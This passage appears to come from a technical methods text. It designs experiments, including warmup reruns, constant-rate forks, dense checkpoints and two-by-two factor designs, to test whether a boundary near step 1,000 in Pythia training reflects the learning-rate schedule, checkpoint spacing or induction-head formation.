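| Order of the data | Tokens | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| A setting that changes at a given step | Step | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Checkpoint spacing | Position on the checkpoint grid | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Induction heads, by the formula | Steps weighted by batch size and text length | 390 | 390 | 505 |

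The rows for step and grid position look alike because neither boundary moves. Saving checkpoints at different steps distinguishes the two, since only the grid artifact would move. The formula's prediction for the longer warmup is the least reliable number in the table, because the formula has no term for the learning rate. If the learning rate does control how fast induction heads form, they would emerge near step 780 instead of 390.

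Real boundaries won't match these numbers exactly. A smaller batch, for example, adds gradient noise, which could slow learning even at the same cumulative learning rate. The experiments can still separate the causes where the predictions differ widely, as they do for a fourfold warmup.

### A longer warmup

A rerun with a 5,720-step warmup is the most informative single experiment for the step-1,000 case. A bend caused by the end of warmup would move beyond step 5,000, while learning paced by the learning rate would take only about twice as many steps as before. The rerun would also test the transition that Song and colleagues report. If the cumulative learning rate determines when that transition happens, it would move from between steps 256 and 512 to between about 512 and 1,024. The original checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 would show almost all of this shift.

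Topollai and Choromanska provide a template for such an experiment. For each of 33 combinations of model size and peak learning rate, they varied the warmup in 128,000-step runs and then held the rate constant, so no later decay could affect the results. When they varied the batch size in other runs, they kept the peak rate the same instead of raising it to compensate. The runs in the table's halved-batch column should also keep the same peak rate, because otherwise two factors would change at once.

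The fit used only checkpoints saved after warmup, so the analysis doesn't date events during warmup. The formula would put the start of induction-head formation near step 1,800 in the main setup, well within the 30,000-step warmup. Anyone who repeats such an ablation could learn a lot by also saving early checkpoints and scoring them for induction heads.

### Holding the learning rate constant in a fork

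Forking a training run leaves the steps before the fork unchanged. If the fork is at step 512, when the Pythia learning rate is 36% of its peak, one branch continues the warmup and the other holds the rate at 36%. Both branches train on the same batches.

In the branch with the constant rate, warmup never ends, so a bend caused by its end can't appear. An event at step 1,200 in the original run comes after a cumulative learning rate equal to about 500 steps at the full rate. If the event depends on reaching that total, it would come at about step 1,640 in the constant-rate branch. If it comes at step 1,200 in both branches, it depends on something other than the cumulative rate.

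The strength of the test depends heavily on the fork point. At step 1,000 the learning rate is already 70% of its peak, so an event due at step 1,192 would move only to about step 1,210, a shift too small for any realistic measurement to detect. An earlier fork gives a stronger test, but the branches still share every step before it. A fork at step 512 can't test the transition that Song and colleagues report, because the transition has already happened by then.

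Holding the learning rate constant does not remove the artifact caused by the checkpoint grid. On the original grid, the learning rate summed between consecutive checkpoints would equal 175 full-rate steps at step 1,000 and 358 from step 2,000 onward. The curve would still rise until step 2,000 and then level off, only at a lower height. The constant-rate fork therefore needs evenly spaced checkpoints.

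Adam's updates depend on its running averages as well as on the weights. If a researcher restarts from saved weights alone, the averages start empty, which may disturb the first steps of both branches. The comparison between the branches is still fair, but neither would reproduce the original run.

### Dense checkpoints and reshuffled data

Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 0 to 4,000 would remove the checkpoint grid as an explanation. In the simple model where representations change in proportion to the learning rate, the change over each 50-step gap would rise linearly until warmup ends at step 1,430 and then stay constant. The corner would move from step 2,000, where the current grid puts it, to step 1,430. A peak above this line at some other step would be evidence of an event in the network.

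A rerun should closely replay the original, because it can start from the same weights and read the same batches. The Pythia developers released the initial weights, and van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for each seed. Small rounding differences would remain. The 4,000 steps are less than 3% of a full run, and the 80 checkpoints of a 70-million-weight model take up about 11 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

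Reshuffling the data is a weaker test here because data order is the least likely cause. The full run covers about 300 billion tokens, roughly the size of the training dataset, so no second pass begins near step 1,000. The developers also planned no change in the data mixture at that point. The ten seeds at each model size already use different data orders, yet their features near step 1,000 agree. A boundary caused by a particular batch would have appeared in one seed but not in the others.

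Changing the content of the data is more useful than changing its order because it can remove the proposed cause. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads*, models trained with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. A Pythia-like run could use 131,072 sequences of 16 tokens per batch to keep the number of tokens per step the same. If the rise and peak in representational change still appear, induction heads are not needed to explain them.

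The reverse result would be harder to interpret, since short contexts also prevent a model from learning many other things. A cleaner experiment would keep the text long but make repetition useless for prediction. The researchers trained models on artificial sequences in which they controlled how often an earlier token returned and how reliably the same token followed it. According to the formula fitted to these runs, when tokens returned in 10% of positions, the heads formed only if the same token followed at least about 37% of the time. When tokens returned in half of positions, the threshold was about 20%. These sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the thresholds would need checking at Pythia's context length.

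### Testing a detector where only the schedule changes

The experiments so far test what caused one boundary. A different experiment tests whether the method that found the boundary also reports one when only the schedule changes. The method in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) is suitable for this test because it can be used without knowing in advance what to look for.

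Their detector compares the text that a model writes at neighbouring checkpoints. For a point between two checkpoints, it pools the output probabilities of the $L$ checkpoints on each side and computes

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of the text $x$ on the two sides. The score is 0 if nobody could tell from a text which side it came from, and 1 if an ideal classifier always could. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at the next, and "no" otherwise. With $L = 1$ the score between them is 0.19. If the model returns to 0.5 immediately afterwards, the odd checkpoint makes up only a sixth of a segment with $L = 6$, and the score drops to 0.0045.

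Arnold and colleagues found this kind of outlier when they applied the method to Pythia at intervals of 1,000 steps. With $L = 1$ and very short prompts, the score peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, a single checkpoint differed from its neighbours and the next one was close to normal again, so they don't count these peaks as transitions. The schedule is an unlikely cause, because Pythia's learning rate decays smoothly through these steps. A faulty file could be one explanation. *Measuring Structured Predictability* left out the 1-billion-weight Pythia model partly because one of its released checkpoints has a defect. With $L = 6$, a peak remained near step 80,000, at about the time when the weights of one layer changed quickly, so this peak is a better candidate for a lasting change.

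The learning rate could also explain why their curves approach zero late in training. For small changes, the score grows with the square of the difference between the two sides, so if the outputs change in proportion to the learning rate, lowering the rate to a tenth divides the score by a hundred. A reader might mistake the resulting flat stretch for a mature final stage.

A test of whether the learning-rate schedule alone produces the step-1,000 boundary could start from the checkpoint at step 10,000. The induction heads formed well before then, and the learning rate is still within about 1% of its peak. One branch keeps the original schedule. The other trains on the same batches, but its learning rate drops to zero and climbs back over 1,430 steps. If the detector reports a boundary at the end of this second warmup, it responds to warmups even when no induction heads are forming, and its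 report near step 1,000 would be weak evidence of anything other than the warmup.

The same two branches can also test the effect of checkpoint spacing. The researcher saves each branch at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps after the fork, then at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and measures representational change between consecutive checkpoints. If the change rises and then levels off at 2,000 steps in the branch with no second warmup, that pattern must come from the spacing. Arnold and colleagues' detector needs evenly spaced checkpoints, so it can't run on the first 1,000 steps of the released models.

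A trained network may respond less strongly to a warmup than a new one does, because its loss surface has already changed shape. A positive result in this test is therefore more informative than a negative one.

### Two factors at once

Changing one factor at a time can't reveal whether a falling learning rate and new data, which mid-training combines, work together. A *two-by-two design* forks four branches from one checkpoint, one for each combination. Suppose the branches reach these scores on a fixed test:

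| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 50 | 56 |
| Decay | 54 | 68 |

Decay adds 4 points with the old data and 12 with the new. The difference between these two effects is the *interaction*:

$$(68-56)-(54-50) = 8$$

If the two factors worked independently, the branch with both would score 60. The extra 8 points come from their interaction. A researcher who had only the two branches with decay would attribute 14 points to the new data, while one who had only the two constant-rate branches would attribute 6. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect of the new data with decay and the second is its effect at a constant rate.

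A positive interaction could mean that the noise of a high learning rate keeps the network from using what it learns from the new data. A negative interaction would suggest that the two factors produce the same gain, for instance if either one alone stops the model from formatting its answers badly. If the interaction is near zero, a researcher can describe the boundary as the sum of two separate causes.

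The OLMo 2 annealing experiments lack a run with new data at a constant learning rate. If the checkpoint before annealing stands in for the constant-rate run on the old data, the known scores on school mathematics are 28.5 for that run, 27.0 for decay with the old data and 52.0 for decay with the new data. A score of about 53 in the missing run would mean that there was no interaction and that the whole gain came from the new data. A score of 35 would give an interaction of 18.5, meaning that most of the new data's effect depended on the decay.

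Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose learning-rate decay lowers a loss of 2.00 to 1.90, new data lower it to 1.60, and both together lower it to 1.52. The separate reductions add up to 0.50 and the combined reduction is 0.48, so the interaction is 0.02. But decay lowers the loss by 5% with either kind of data, so there is no interaction in percentage terms. A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, and distrust an interaction that vanishes on another reasonable scale.

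Interactions are also noisy, because each is calculated from four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6, so the 8 points above could easily be due to chance. With three forks per cell, the standard error falls to about 3.5, and 8 points would be more than twice that.

For the step-1,000 case, Pythia has no change of mixture, so the natural factors are whether the learning rate keeps rising after step 512 or stays constant, and whether the data allow induction heads to form, as ordinary text does. The outcome is the increase in representational change between steps 512 and 2,000, measured at even spacing. If the increase depends only on the schedule, it appears in both runs with a rising learning rate, and if it depends only on the heads, it appears in both runs with ordinary text. A large interaction would support the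 view that the heads form quickly only once the learning rate is high enough. The two data conditions need separate runs from step 0 rather than a fork at step 512, because heads may already have begun to form by then.

### Costs and limits

Running five versions of the first 8,000 steps, with three seeds each, takes 120,000 steps, a little less than one full Pythia run. With a 14-million-weight model, this would take roughly 1% of the computation for one full run at 1.4 billion weights, while at 1.4 billion weights it would take nearly as much as training that model again.

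Some comparisons need no new training. *Pythia* (2023) reports that its developers trained the whole suite twice. In the first version, the learning rate of the 6.9- and 12-billion-weight models fell to zero, while in the second it stopped at 10% of the peak, as in the smaller models. At step 130,000 the rates differ about sixfold. Both versions are public, so researchers can check whether a late boundary moves or vanishes between them. If it does, the schedule may have caused it, but the comparison cannot confirm this because the developers changed other settings as well. The comparison is also uninformative near step 1,000, where the two schedules are almost identical.

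Forks save computation by sharing their parent's earlier training, but this is also their main weakness. Ten forks from one parent show only how that parent responds to a change, and if it had an unusual start, all ten inherit it. Three forks from each of three parents with different seeds take less computation and support a broader claim.

Changing the schedule also changes the path that the weights take. A longer warmup takes the network through a different sequence of states, so a similar boundary at a later step may have a different cause. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* found that, with the training text fixed at a billion tokens, larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but the final loss improved only up to 64 sequences per batch and then got worse. It leaves open whether models that form the heads earlier reach similar solutions.

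Tracking an event by its content instead of its training step helps with this problem. Here, that means measuring the copying score of individual heads, and how much the model benefits from a longer context, in every run. Barez and colleagues describe a further check, which is to measure the loss along a straight line through weight space between two networks. A hump in the loss suggests that the networks use different mechanisms, but a flat line doesn't guarantee that they use the same one.

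How well results from small reruns apply to larger models depends on the claim. The timing of induction heads seems to transfer well, because the formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion weights without a term for size. Boundaries from weight statistics are more doubtful, since the steps at which the hidden Markov model changed state varied from one Pythia size to the next. The peak learning rate also makes comparison harder, because it is five times as high in the smallest models as in the 1.4-billion-weight one. At the same step, and with the same fraction of warmup completed, these models therefore have very different cumulative learning rates. If a rerun at 14 million weights showed that the step-1,000 boundary follows the schedule, the obvious next check would be a single rerun of the first 8,000 steps at 1.4 billion weights with the longer warmup, which would take under 6%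 of the compute of the full run.
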